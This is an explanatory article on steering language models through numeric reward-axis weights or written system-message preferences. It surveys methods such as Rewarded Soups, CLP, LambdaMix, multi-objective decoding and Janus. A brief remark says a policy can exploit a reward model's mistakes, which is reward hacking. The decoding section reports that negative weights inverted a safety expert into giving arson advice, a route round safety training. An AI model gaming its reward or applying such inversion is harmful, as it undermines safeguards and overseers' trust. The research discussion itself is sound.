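# Steering Language Models with Numeric Weights or Written Preferences

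## What a weight vector and a written preference each tell a model

People want different things from a large language model's answers. A lawyer may want every caveat, while someone who has just opened a letter from a hospital laboratory may want five plain sentences. Developers and researchers have built two main ways for users to tell a model what they want. In one, the user sets numbers on a short list of qualities that a developer chose beforehand, such as detail, harmlessness or humour. In the other, the user describes the desired answer in ordinary language.

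ChatGPT users can already use both methods. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI added settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use in December 2025, each with the options more, less or default. These work alongside custom instructions, a free-text field where users describe how they prefer the model to respond, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026). The three options are much coarser than the numbers that researchers use, but the principle is the same because the user picks a point on axes that OpenAI chose.

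### Policies, reward models and axes

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Researchers who train a model towards human preferences call it the policy, to distinguish it from the model that scores its responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard training in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. Then they ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, which is often far easier than writing an ideal answer, and fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, they adjust the policy so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because without it the policy can learn to exploit the reward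 model's mistakes.

One of the survey's comparisons concerns the question of who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the rater preferred that answer. A reward model turns many such choices into a score r for any answer, on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

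P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal scores the probability is 50%; with a gap of one point it is about 73%.

A single score hides the reason for the choice. The rater may have liked the correct name, or the caution, or the length. Researchers who want the balance to stay adjustable therefore keep several scores apart, each for one quality that they fix before training. Each such quality is a reward axis. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, use the common arrangement of one reward model per axis plus a weight vector w, which holds one number per axis. The numbers are non-negative and sum to one, and the total reward is the weighted sum

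R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K.

Training a separate policy for every weight vector would require a training run for each one, so developers usually prefer to train a single policy that takes the vector as an extra input. They reward the policy according to that vector, so its behaviour comes to depend on the input. This is called conditioning, and it works with text as well as numbers. A textual condition usually goes in the system message, which Microsoft's *System prompt engineering* defines as a set of natural-language instructions that runs behind the scenes and shapes every response. Anthropic's *System prompts* lists tone guidelines and style guidance among the things developers can put there.

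### One request, put both ways

Suppose a patient types:

"Explain my test results in plain words, slightly shorter than usual, and do not soften bad news unless I say my daughter is reading."

The first four words state the task, and the rest state a preference about how to carry it out. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) separate the two in the same way in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*. They put the preference in the system message, as a "meta-instruction" for whatever request follows, and leave the task in the user's message.

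Suppose the developer offers three axes (detail, plainness and warmth), and the patient, or someone helping, sets their weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The letter shows kidney function far below normal, and there are two candidate answers. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Candidate answer | Detail | Plainness | Warmth | Total at (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | Total at (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
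| Long, technical, gentle | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Short, plain, blunt | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The plain answer wins at the patient's setting but loses at the other. The vector records that plainness matters most to the patient, three times as much as either of the others, provided the three scores run over similar ranges. If warmth scores ran from −10 to 10 and plainness scores from −1 to 1, warmth would still dominate the total despite its smaller weight. The patient can store the vector, reuse it later, or lower the weight on plainness slightly, to 0.55.

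The patient's condition about the daughter is lost, though, because the vector (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) applies to every message until somebody changes it. The patient could keep a second vector with more warmth and switch to it when the daughter sits down, but then the patient is applying the "unless" by hand. Some systems compute a new vector for each message. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to output the weights from the prompt, and the network in Meta-Aligner does much the same. Such a network might well raise warmth when the word "daughter" appears, but it would do so because of what it learned from answers that scored well in general. Its training data contain no rule from this patient.

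The vector also doesn't distinguish softening from warmth. Softening bad news makes it sound less bad than it is, whereas warmth is a matter of tone. "I'm sorry, this is a hard letter to get. Your kidneys are working at under a third of the normal rate" is warm but not softened. "Kidney function is somewhat reduced" is cool in tone but heavily softened. If the vector has only a warmth axis, the closest setting to "do not soften" is less warmth, which removes the kindness and may well leave the euphemism in place. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says the lower warmth setting should give a more neutral tone at the same length and completeness. That setting is therefore suited to changing tone alone, but this patient wants the news unsoftened.

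A request for "shorter" has a less obvious problem. Weights cannot go below zero, so a user can stop rewarding detail but cannot penalize it. Even with a weight of zero on detail, a policy could still write at length if length happened to raise its plainness score. To ask for less detail, the user needs a separate axis, such as brevity, or numbers with a different meaning. In Rewards-in-Context, an earlier method, the numbers are target scores for each axis, which requires someone to know the range each score can take. *One Model for All* (2026) also treats the user's numbers as targets, and its training pushes the policy's actual scores towards them. A target of 0.2 for detail then specifies a certain amount of detail, whereas a weight of 0.2 only sets how much detail matters relative to the other axes.

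The written sentence avoids these gaps but is vague in other ways. A tenth fewer words would count as "slightly" shorter, and perhaps a quarter would too. "Usual" could mean the model's normal answer to this sort of question or the answers this patient is used to getting. A developer would not always find a setting that matches the request. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) describes a verbosity setting with three values, low, medium (the default) and high, so "slightly shorter than usual" falls between two of them. If the setting conflicts with an explicit written instruction, the instruction takes precedence, so a request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at any verbosity. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that prompting has no explicit mechanism for continuously adjusting the strength of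 a behaviour.

A weight vector has that mechanism, but it does not define "slightly" either. Lowering the weight on detail from 0.20 to 0.15 changes the input by an exact amount, but one has to measure how many words this removes from the answer.

The exception is also ambiguous. The patient may want bad news softened when the daughter is reading, or may merely allow it. If the patient mentions her once, it is unclear whether she is still reading ten messages later.

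### Form, training and point of action

A designer makes three separate decisions that discussions of "steering" often conflate. The designer chooses whether the user supplies a preference as numbers or words, what to train the model on, and where in the computation the preference takes effect.

Numeric weights can be given to a model as text. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) present one such method, MAESTRO, in *Which Preferences to Train On?* A user who wants an 80/20 balance supplies two numbers, and the system writes "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in front of the question. The policy then processes the weights like any other words. *One Model for All* also puts the numbers ahead of the prompt, with a special marker before each number.

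Other methods use the same kind of vector elsewhere. Rewarded Soups averages the parameters of one expert model per axis in the proportions given by the vector. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Engineers also call them weights, but they are different from the user's weights. Multi-objective decoding keeps the experts separate, runs all of them at every step and mixes their next-token probabilities, so the vector acts during decoding, when probabilities are turned into words. In Meta-Aligner, a small network converts the user's weights into a list of numbers that the system adds to the model's final internal state, just before it computes next-token probabilities.

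A written preference can also be converted into numbers. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to turn a written description of the wanted behaviour into a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations (the internal values it computes while processing text). Adding this vector to the activations shifts the model's output, and multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller number makes the shift stronger or weaker. Sun and colleagues report that the method performs about as well as putting the request in the prompt, and that it also works for descriptions absent from its training.

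Whether a written preference keeps numeric weights depends on its wording. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares a weight vector that acts on activations with a written instruction to give equal emphasis to some values and no special emphasis to others. The paper points out that this instruction carries no numeric weights, so every vector with the same active values produces the same prompt, whether the split is 90/10 or 50/50. The MAESTRO prefix is also a sentence, but it keeps the numbers.

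Whether the numbers in a sentence affect a model's response therefore depends on its training. During MAESTRO's training, the system draws a weight vector, generates a response under the matching prefix and rewards the response by the weighted sum, so "80%" and "60%" lead to different rewards. A model without such training has not learned to link the same phrase to a reward. Whether a model follows written preferences also depends on training. Lee, Park and colleagues found in early experiments that the open-source models of the time, unlike proprietary ones, could not adapt to a preference in the system message. They suspected the cause was training on one generic message such as "You are a helpful assistant", so they trained their own model, Janus, on varied messages.

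Papers use the word "steering" for different things. Lee and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean conditioning on a stated preference, not intervening on activations or parameters, while Yang and colleagues use "activation steering" for an intervention on activations. Two results about steering may therefore concern methods that act at different points, even when the user's input looks identical. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) takes another approach and groups prompting with decoding methods, since both leave the model's parameters unchanged.

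### Preferences absent from training

No developer can train a model on every preference, so much of the comparison depends on how each method handles preferences that were not in training. A preference can be "unseen" in three senses, and a system that handles one may fail at another.

The mildest case is a new weighting of known axes. The policy trained on detail, plainness and warmth in many proportions, probably including some close to the patient's (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), but never on that exact weighting.

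A new combination of known values is a further step from the training data. Some training messages included a request for plain words and some included a request for bad news without padding, but none included both. Whether a model can follow both at once has to be tested.

A request can also involve a new axis, a quality that no score or description in training covered. "Softness, but only when a child is present" may be one example. The weight vector has no entry for it, and adding one requires building another reward model and, for a conditioned policy, retraining. A patient can write the request at any time, but this guarantees only that the model receives it. It is also harder to establish that an axis is new when preferences are written as text, because the model was trained on a huge amount of ordinary writing before any preference training, and some of that was surely about breaking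 bad news to families. "Absent from training" can safely mean only that the developer's preference data did not include the axis.

Numeric weights and written preferences can be compared on three questions. One is reach, or which of these unseen preferences an interface can handle. Another is whether people can operate the interface. Liu and colleagues, who built the Preference Orchestrator, write that users often struggle to find the right weights, for instance when balancing honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness in advice on a sensitive political topic. That is plausible, but they state it as a premise for their method, and it is little evidence of whether the same users do better with written preferences.

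The two formats also differ in how an auditor can check afterwards that the model did as the user asked. If the hospital logs (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the auditor can rescore the answer with the reward models, though the scores are only as good as those models. If the hospital logs the patient's sentence, the auditor can see at once what the patient wanted, but must judge whether "somewhat reduced" counts as softening.

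## How weights over reward axes steer a model

Developers who let users set a weight vector usually want a policy whose answers earn a high weighted reward and that stays close to the model they started from. They approximate this policy in several ways, and the method they choose determines how much training and memory they need, and how much quality they lose, to let users change the weights.

### The target policy

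Write x for the user's prompt, y for one possible response, and π(y|x) for the probability that the policy π answers x with y. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it stood before reward training. A response's scores, one per axis, form the list r(x, y), and w·r(x, y) is their weighted sum. Developers look for the policy that makes

E[w·r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

as large as possible. E stands for the average over the responses that π produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. It is zero when the two agree, and large when π often writes things that the reference policy would almost never write. The positive number β sets the price of moving.

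For a fixed w, this problem has an exact solution:

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(w·r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here exp(a) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power a, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to one. The objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_w). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π_w, so π_w maximizes the objective. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives a wider family of such solutions, in which other penalties replace KL.

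The formula is easier to read for a pair of responses, because Z(x) cancels:

π_w(A) / π_w(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) · exp((w·r(A) − w·r(B)) / β)

For any two responses, the policy multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends only on the difference between their weighted scores, divided by β. Adding a constant to every detail score therefore has no effect on the policy, but doubling every detail score changes it considerably. The formula cannot be applied directly to a language model because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write.

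### Three answers to the same letter

Take the patient with the kidney results again, with two axes, detail and plainness, and three candidate answers with invented scores. Answer A gives every figure in the letter and scores (0.9, 0.2). Answer B is short and plain and scores (0.5, 0.7). Answer C keeps the main figures, explains some of the terms and scores (0.68, 0.43). If w is the weight on detail, plainness gets 1 − w, and the totals are:

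- A: 0.2 + 0.7w
- B: 0.7 − 0.2w
- C: 0.43 + 0.25w

The first case is the limit as β shrinks towards zero, where the highest total is always selected. B's total, 0.7 − 0.2w, is highest until w = 0.556, where it equals A's total, 0.2 + 0.7w. Above that weight, A's total is highest. At the crossing, A and B both score 0.589 and C scores 0.569. C's total is never closer to the highest than this, so no weight selects C.

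C has more detail than B and is plainer than A, so neither is better on both axes. C is therefore on the Pareto front of these three answers, the set of options that can't be improved on one axis without getting worse on another. But it falls just short of the straight line between A and B. On average, a policy that gave A to 45% of patients and B to 55% would match C's detail (0.68) and exceed its plainness (0.475 against 0.43). Each patient reads only one answer, though, so a patient who wanted a middling amount of detail would get either the long answer or the short one. In their MAESTRO paper, Lee and colleagues call the points of the Pareto front that weighted sums yield "supported", and C is an unsupported point.

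Now suppose the developer replaces the detail reward model with one that ranks answers identically but gives scores twice as large. A becomes (1.8, 0.2), B becomes (1.0, 0.7) and C becomes (1.36, 0.43). The answers are the same, but the detail weight at which the choice switches from B to A falls from 0.556 to 0.385. A patient who kept the detail weight at 0.45 would get the short answer before the replacement and the long one after it.

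With a larger β, the policy shifts gradually between answers instead of jumping. The table below uses the original detail scores and a reference policy that writes A, B and C equally often.

| Weight on detail | Highest total | Share of A / B / C at β = 0.01 | Share of A / B / C at β = 0.1 | Average detail score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | B | 0 / 100 / 0% | 3 / 83 / 14% | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | B | 0 / 100 / 0% | 15 / 60 / 25% | 0.60 |
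| 0.5 | B | 1 / 98 / 1% | 27 / 45 / 28% | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | A | 96 / 2 / 2% | 43 / 29 / 29% | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | A | 100 / 0 / 0% | 72 / 8 / 20% | 0.82 |

At β = 0.1, raising the detail weight by 0.1 multiplies the odds of A over B by e^0.9, about 2.5. At β = 0.01, the same step multiplies them by e^9, about 8,100, so the policy still changes abruptly. At a very large β, the weights have little effect and each answer's probability returns to about a third.

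C now appears in more than a quarter of the answers at weights near the middle, though it is never the most likely answer. It could be if the original model already favoured it. For example, if the original model wrote C half the time and A and B a quarter each, C would lead at w = 0.556 and β = 0.1, with 45%. That lead would come from the original model's higher probability for C, since the weighted score still ranks C last at that setting.

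A weight therefore specifies how much one axis counts relative to the others, in the reward models' units, but not how much of that quality the answer will have. In the table, a detail weight of 0.2 goes with an average detail score of 0.54, and that score would change with a different β, reference model or set of possible answers.

### Averaging separately trained models

The most direct approximation is to train a separate policy for each weight vector on a grid. With steps of 0.1, this takes 11 training runs for two axes, 66 for three and 286 for four. A coarser grid needs fewer runs, but small changes in the weights can change the best policy a lot.

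*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that needs much less compute, and most later papers compare their methods with it. It trains one expert per axis, starting each from the same model and using only that axis's reward. It then takes a weighted average of the experts' parameters, so at a setting of (0.3, 0.7) every parameter is 0.3 times the first expert's value plus 0.7 times the second's. The user can change the weights without any new training, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single expert. However, the system has to store one expert per axis and redo the average for each new setting.

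A neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and averaging two unrelated networks generally produces nonsense. Rame and colleagues therefore rely on a working hypothesis called linear mode connectivity. In their version, the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the experts do on average. They argue that this holds because the experts start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it, and they note that it fails for networks trained from scratch.

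Their main language test used LLaMA-7B, with one reward for a summary's completeness and another for its factual accuracy. They compared the averaged models with policies trained separately for many weightings, measuring the area between each method's set of trade-offs and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The averaged models scored 0.367 on news articles and the separately trained ones 0.340, while on Reddit posts they scored 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging the models from two training runs therefore worked nearly as well overall as training a separate model for each weighting.

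However, the method has no general guarantee. Shi and colleagues prove that, with the usual KL penalty, sometimes no average of the experts' parameters gives the best policy for a given weighting. They also give a simple example of how the method can fail. A language model's attention layers multiply two matrices together, so flipping the sign of both leaves the product and the expert's behaviour unchanged. But averaging the flipped matrices with another expert's unflipped ones can cancel them out. Experts that start from a common model are unlikely to differ this drastically, but the example shows that two experts can behave well separately and still produce a poor model when averaged.

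### Training one model on many weightings

Rewarded Soups trains its experts only at the pure settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) and relies on the points in between turning out well. In *Conditioned Language Policy* (2024), Wang, Kidambi and colleagues at Google kept the averaging but trained the intermediate settings too. Their method, Conditional Language Policy (CLP), keeps a separate copy of some of the model's parameters for each axis and shares the rest. At every training step, the system draws a random weight vector, averages the copies in those proportions, generates a response with the resulting model and scores it with the same weights. It then updates the copies and the shared parameters together. When a user changes w, the system recomputes the average once and then generates text at the ordinary speed.

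Training also varies the strength of the KL penalty at random, so a user can set it too, to control how far the model may depart from its starting point.

Developers can choose which parameters to copy. Wang and colleagues tried copying all of them, only the attention layers, and only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. They tested these versions on news summaries, using small models of 220 million parameters and up to three rewards (word overlap with a reference summary, factual support in the source, and a learned quality score). With the same number of training steps, CLP and a version with the weights in the prompt mostly achieved better trade-offs between two rewards than Rewarded Soups. With three rewards, Rewarded Soups did best when all the weight was on one reward, where it is just a model trained for that reward. The full version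 of CLP did best at every mixed setting. Copying only the attention layers worked nearly as well and used about a fifth of the extra memory.

The last-layer version needed the fewest resources but steered worst, with its results bunched together instead of spread along the front. This is relevant to Meta-Aligner, a more recent design in which Xu and colleagues add a vector to the model's final internal state. The vector depends only on w, so it adds the same amounts to the next-token scores at every position in a response. A setting of w could make "sorry" more likely throughout, but any finer adaptation has to come from how the rest of the model learned to work with those fixed shifts.

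Most newer designs use low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the large model frozen. *Panacea* (2024) has one adapter and inserts the user's weights into it as scaling factors. Li and colleagues' hierarchical experts (2025) have several adapters and a router that selects and combines them. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same mechanisms to condition the model on a different number, its sensitivity to risk.

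Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, give each axis its own adapter and train all the adapters together. In their method, LambdaMix, the weights of a layer are

W(w) = W₀ + c · (w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂),

where W₀ is the frozen layer, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ are the two adapters and c is a fixed constant. Each training step begins with a weight vector, say (0.7, 0.3). The system mixes the adapters in those proportions, writes eight responses to a prompt and scores each of them on both axes. It then combines the scores with the same weights and changes the adapters so that the better responses in the group become more likely. Training starts at (0.5, 0.5) and gradually takes in more extreme settings. A user who changes w afterwards gets a new mixture of the same two adapters.

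LambdaMix also deals with the problem of the doubled detail scores by standardising each axis within the group before combining the scores. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so any fixed multiplier cancels. If A, B and C were the whole group, the switch from B to A would come at a detail weight of 0.500 with either the original or the doubled scores. But the scale now depends on which responses are in the group. If C's detail score were 0.1 instead of 0.68, the switch would move to 0.67, even though A and B had not changed. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that the training therefore need not follow any fixed weighted sum of the raw scores.

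In their tests, standardising improved the trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness on all four models. It helped on two of four models for maths problems with formatting instructions, and on neither of the two models tested for rewriting comments to hide personal attributes. Both scores in the maths task already ran from 0 to 1, and Karouzos and Aletras suggest that standardising them gives extra weight to whichever score varies less within a group.

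The table gives their results for helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B. Each range is the difference between the highest and lowest average score as the weight goes from 0 to 1. The area covered summarizes the available trade-offs after rescaling both scores, and a larger area is better.

| Method | Training runs | Added parameters stored | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness | Area covered |
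|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 13.2 million | 1.93 | 1.98 | 0.874 |
| Weights written in the prompt | 1 | 6.6 million | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.776 |
| Adapters averaged after training (Rewarded Soups) | 2 | 13.2 million | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.743 |
| Hierarchical experts | 3 | 19.9 million | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.760 |
| Five fixed policies | 5 | 33.1 million | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.741 |

LambdaMix gives the user a much wider range of control than any of the alternatives, and it needs only one training run. The only alternative that also needs one run puts the weights in the prompt, and it has the narrowest ranges in the table. Karouzos and Aletras also tested which part of the training matters. The range in helpfulness fell from 1.93 to 0.12 when they varied the adapter mixture but always scored responses at (0.5, 0.5), and to 0.14 when they varied the scoring but always generated with an even mixture.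 The weights apparently have little effect unless training rewards each mixture for the matching priorities.

The comparison is incomplete, though, because it includes only the prompt version of CLP, not the version that averages parameters, which is LambdaMix's closest relative. The other conditioned methods were reimplemented in LambdaMix's own training set-up. Three of them (Panacea, *One Model for All* and PRISM, a 2026 method that combines predictions) covered areas of 0.69 to 0.71, hardly more than the untrained model's 0.685, so they may not have been trained enough. LambdaMix also lost to hierarchical experts on Olmo 3 7B in both tasks that included that model, scoring 0.763 against 0.784 on helpfulness and harmlessness. All the experiments used only two axes.

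Even when average scores move in the right direction, the scores of a single answer may not. Karouzos and Aletras show three replies to a question about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declines and offers ethical strategies. With equal weights, it explains scarcity tactics and warns against fake countdown timers. With all the weight on helpfulness, it describes price anchoring with an ethical caveat. Across the three replies, the helpfulness score rises from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0. The harmlessness score falls from 10.6 to 5.8, then rises to 7.8 even though its weight drops from a half to zero.

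### Combining models while they write

The formula for the target policy suggests another way to use experts. If each expert is the exact optimum for its own axis, then expert i has probabilities proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_i(x, y) / β). Raise each expert's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiply them together, and the result is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / β),

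which is the target policy for w. The weights sum to one, so π_ref appears exactly once. The experts have to share the same reference policy and the same β.

In the example with β = 0.1, the detail expert writes A 88.6% of the time, B 1.6% and C 9.8%. The plainness expert writes A 0.6% of the time, B 93.1% and C 6.3%. Multiplying the square roots of their probabilities and rescaling gives 27% for A, 45% for B and 28% for C, matching the w = 0.5 row in the earlier table. C reaches 28%, although each expert writes it less than 10% of the time, because each expert gives C a much higher probability than it gives the other expert's most likely answer. A plain average of the two experts' probabilities would give C only 8%.

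Shi and colleagues built multi-objective decoding on this identity. For each new token, the system multiplies the experts' next-token probabilities together, with the user's weights as exponents, and picks the token with the highest product. The user can change w even halfway through an answer, without retraining or re-averaging any models. However, the system must hold all the experts in memory and run each of them for every token. Wang and colleagues found that a related method, which runs two models per token, took about twice as long as CLP. The experts must share a vocabulary but can differ in size, so Shi and colleagues could combine a 7-billion-parameter model with two 13-billion-parameter ones.

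The identity holds for whole responses, but the system applies it one token at a time, which Shi and colleagues list as a possible cause of lower quality. With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally on a LLaMA-2 model, the method's overall reward was still 12.8% higher than that from averaging parameters. When the two axes were harmlessness and humour, it scored lower than policies trained separately for each weighting.

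Combining models in this way also allows negative weights, because the exponents only have to sum to one. Shi and colleagues tried settings such as (2, −1) and (5, −4) on a helpfulness expert and a safety expert. The harmlessness score fell steadily from −8.26 at (1, 0) to −14.88 at (5, −4), where the model gave enthusiastic advice on setting a house on fire. Parameter averaging at (5, −4) produced the word "Start" over and over. With negative weights, a user could penalise detail without a separate axis for brevity. But a service that accepts them also lets people turn a safety expert into its opposite without anyone training an unsafe model.

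Equal weights don't necessarily produce a balanced model. Shi and colleagues combined a coding model with two general ones. On a coding test, the coding model alone scored 41.7, and the general models scored 26.2 and 27.4. With about a third of the weight on each model, the combination scored 22.0, below all three. With 0.75 of the weight on the coding model, it scored 45.1, above all three.

Later work has tried to avoid running several full models. According to Karouzos and Aletras, the earlier GenARM needed a separate reward model for each axis, while PARM, a 2025 method, guides a frozen policy with a single reward model that takes the user's weights as input.

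### Numbers in the prompt

Putting the weights in the prompt as text requires the least storage and compute. The system runs a single policy with a few extra tokens in its input and doesn't need to store or merge experts.

Evidence on how well it works to put the weights in the prompt is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, prompted models matched CLP on quality, but their answers clustered around a few trade-offs. They needed about 60,000 training steps before the weights had a clear effect, whereas parameter averaging needed about 10,000. This slow learning may partly explain why the prompt baseline did poorly against LambdaMix, since Karouzos and Aletras trained every method for only 500 updates, though a step in one study is not equivalent to an update in the other. Lee and colleagues report better results for MAESTRO, which keeps the weights in the prompt and chooses which weightings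 to train on by where the policy does worst. It matched or beat methods that keep several models, using 8.95 GPU-hours of training.

Two earlier methods, SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024), also put numbers in the prompt, but these are target scores rather than weights. Both methods use supervised fine-tuning. Developers label existing answers with their scores on every axis, then train the model to produce each answer from its prompt and scores. This training does not maximise a weighted sum. The model learns what answers with given scores look like, and at the time of use someone supplies the scores that the next answer should have. Rewards-in-Context can also start from a user's weights, but it needs a mapping function to turn them into target scores.

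In the kidney results example, a target score can request an answer like C, which no weight could do. C would enter the training data with the label "detail 0.68, plainness 0.43", so a patient who wants medium detail can ask for those values, regardless of whether A or B would earn a higher total. But the patient can also ask for scores that no answer in the example has, such as 0.9 for both detail and plainness. That request doesn't indicate which axis the patient would rather give up, while a weight vector does.

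Targets depend on the reward model's units as much as weights do. If the developer relabels the training data with the doubled detail scores and retrains the model, C's detail label becomes 1.36 and B's becomes 1.0. A patient whose saved setting is still 0.68 would then be asking for less detail than any of the three answers contains.

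## How models are trained to follow written preferences

A developer cannot multiply a written preference by a score, as with a numeric weight, so the policy has to be trained on several answers to the same request, each paired with the written preference that called for it. Ordinary preference data do not record why a rater chose an answer, so Lee and colleagues generated their own data to build Janus.

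### The Multifaceted Collection

The researchers started with 65,653 user requests from five existing datasets, after removing requests with phrases such as "you are" or "imagine", which often carry a preference of their own. Then they drew up a small tree of qualities by hand, with four dimensions at the top (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness), 18 subdimensions below them, such as tone and conciseness, and 107 values at the bottom, such as using bullet points or admitting mistakes.

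OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo produced the rest. For each request, Lee and colleagues gave it a few entries from the tree as examples and had it write four new preferences to suit the request, one per dimension. They did this three times per request. GPT-4 Turbo then turned each set of four into a paragraph-long system message and answered the request under that message. The dataset, called the Multifaceted Collection, has 196,956 system messages, each with an answer, and covers 6,027 subdimensions and 797,904 values.

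The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because it comes to about four values per system message, most of them worded for one request. The background-knowledge entries include "Familiar with basic java syntax but new to algorithms" and "Familiarity with basic sql", which most users would probably call one preference applied to two topics. The tree still helped keep preferences relevant. In a trial of ten samples without it, Lee and colleagues let GPT-4 Turbo invent preferences freely, and some were irrelevant, such as an interest in nutrition for a maths problem that happened to involve apples.

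Each request appears in the collection three times, with a different message each time. For example, a request to explain a hospital letter might come with one message describing a nurse who wants every figure, another describing a reader who knows no medicine, and a third describing a relative who frightens easily. Because the request is the same each time, the model can only produce the matching answer by using the message. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on these examples for about a day and called the result Janus.

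### Testing Janus on new system messages

For the test, Lee and colleagues took 315 requests from five benchmarks and had GPT-4 Turbo write three new system messages for each. Student annotators checked the 945 items, and Lee and colleagues removed 24, leaving 921. The new messages share few word sequences with the training messages but fall under the same four dimensions, so these "unseen" messages are less new to the model than messages on a new dimension would be.

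In the human comparison, students saw one answer from Janus and one from another model. They could pick the better answer, call both good or call both poor. The published "tie+win" rates add Janus's wins to the cases where both answers were good, and leave out ties between two poor answers. The rates are 75.2% against Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% against GPT-4. These are not the shares that Janus won outright, since two models that both gave good answers every time would each score 100%. (The paper's introduction has lower figures, including 57.9% against a GPT-4 model, but the abstract and the results section agree on the rates given here.)

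GPT-4 Turbo also scored each answer from 1 to 5 on all four dimensions. Lee and colleagues ran the same test on versions of Janus trained without part of the data.

| Model | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Ordinary instruction training | 3.93 |
| Janus variant | Generally helpful answers, no system messages | 3.88 |
| Janus variant | Generally helpful answers, stock system messages | 3.87 |
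| Janus variant | Varied answers, no system messages | 4.01 |
| Janus | Varied answers with their system messages | 4.17 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Ordinary instruction training | 4.10 |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary instruction training | 4.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary instruction training | 4.35 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Ordinary instruction training | 4.39 |

Training on varied answers alone raised the score by 0.13, and showing the model the message that prompted each answer added another 0.16. Stock messages such as "You are a helpful assistant" made no difference, which fits Lee and colleagues' suspicion about why open models ignored preferences. The amount of data mattered little, as a version trained on a third of the collection scored 4.14.

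Llama 3 70B Instruct did better than Janus without any of this training, but it has ten times as many parameters. Comparing models of the same size is fairer. When Lee and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on their collection, it scored 0.01 to 0.52 higher than Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on four of the five parts of the test and 0.03 lower on the fifth. The training seems to help, though a developer in 2024 could gain as much or more by using a larger model.

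### Doubts about the scores

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training answers, the test messages, the scoring guides and the reference answers that define a perfect score, and it also did the scoring. Janus learned to write like GPT-4 Turbo, so a judge that compares every answer with one of GPT-4 Turbo's may well favour Janus. The bias can't be overwhelming, because Llama 3 70B Instruct outscored GPT-4 Turbo. The human comparison is only a partial check on this bias, since the students used the same reference answers and scoring guides.

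Many of the reference answers were also flawed. The annotators initially rated 70% of them as good and found that another 23.7% answered the request but did not follow the system message. Only 24 of 945 items were removed, so most of the flawed answers must have stayed in the test. The scores are also noisy, since the paper lists the same version of GPT-4 at 4.10 in the main results and at 4.27 beside the ablation, a difference as large as the gain from showing Janus its system messages.

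Lee and colleagues also reran the test without giving the models any system message, while the judge still scored the answers against the preferences in the missing message. The scores of Janus and GPT-4 Turbo fell only slightly, whereas Mistral 7B Instruct's fell much more. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it may also mean that much of the score rewards general quality. In that case, Janus's score of 4.17 is weak evidence that it followed any particular preference. Comparing a model's answers to one request under three different system messages gives somewhat better evidence. Janus's answers overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than GPT-4 Turbo's (0.28), so they did change with the message, at least in wording.

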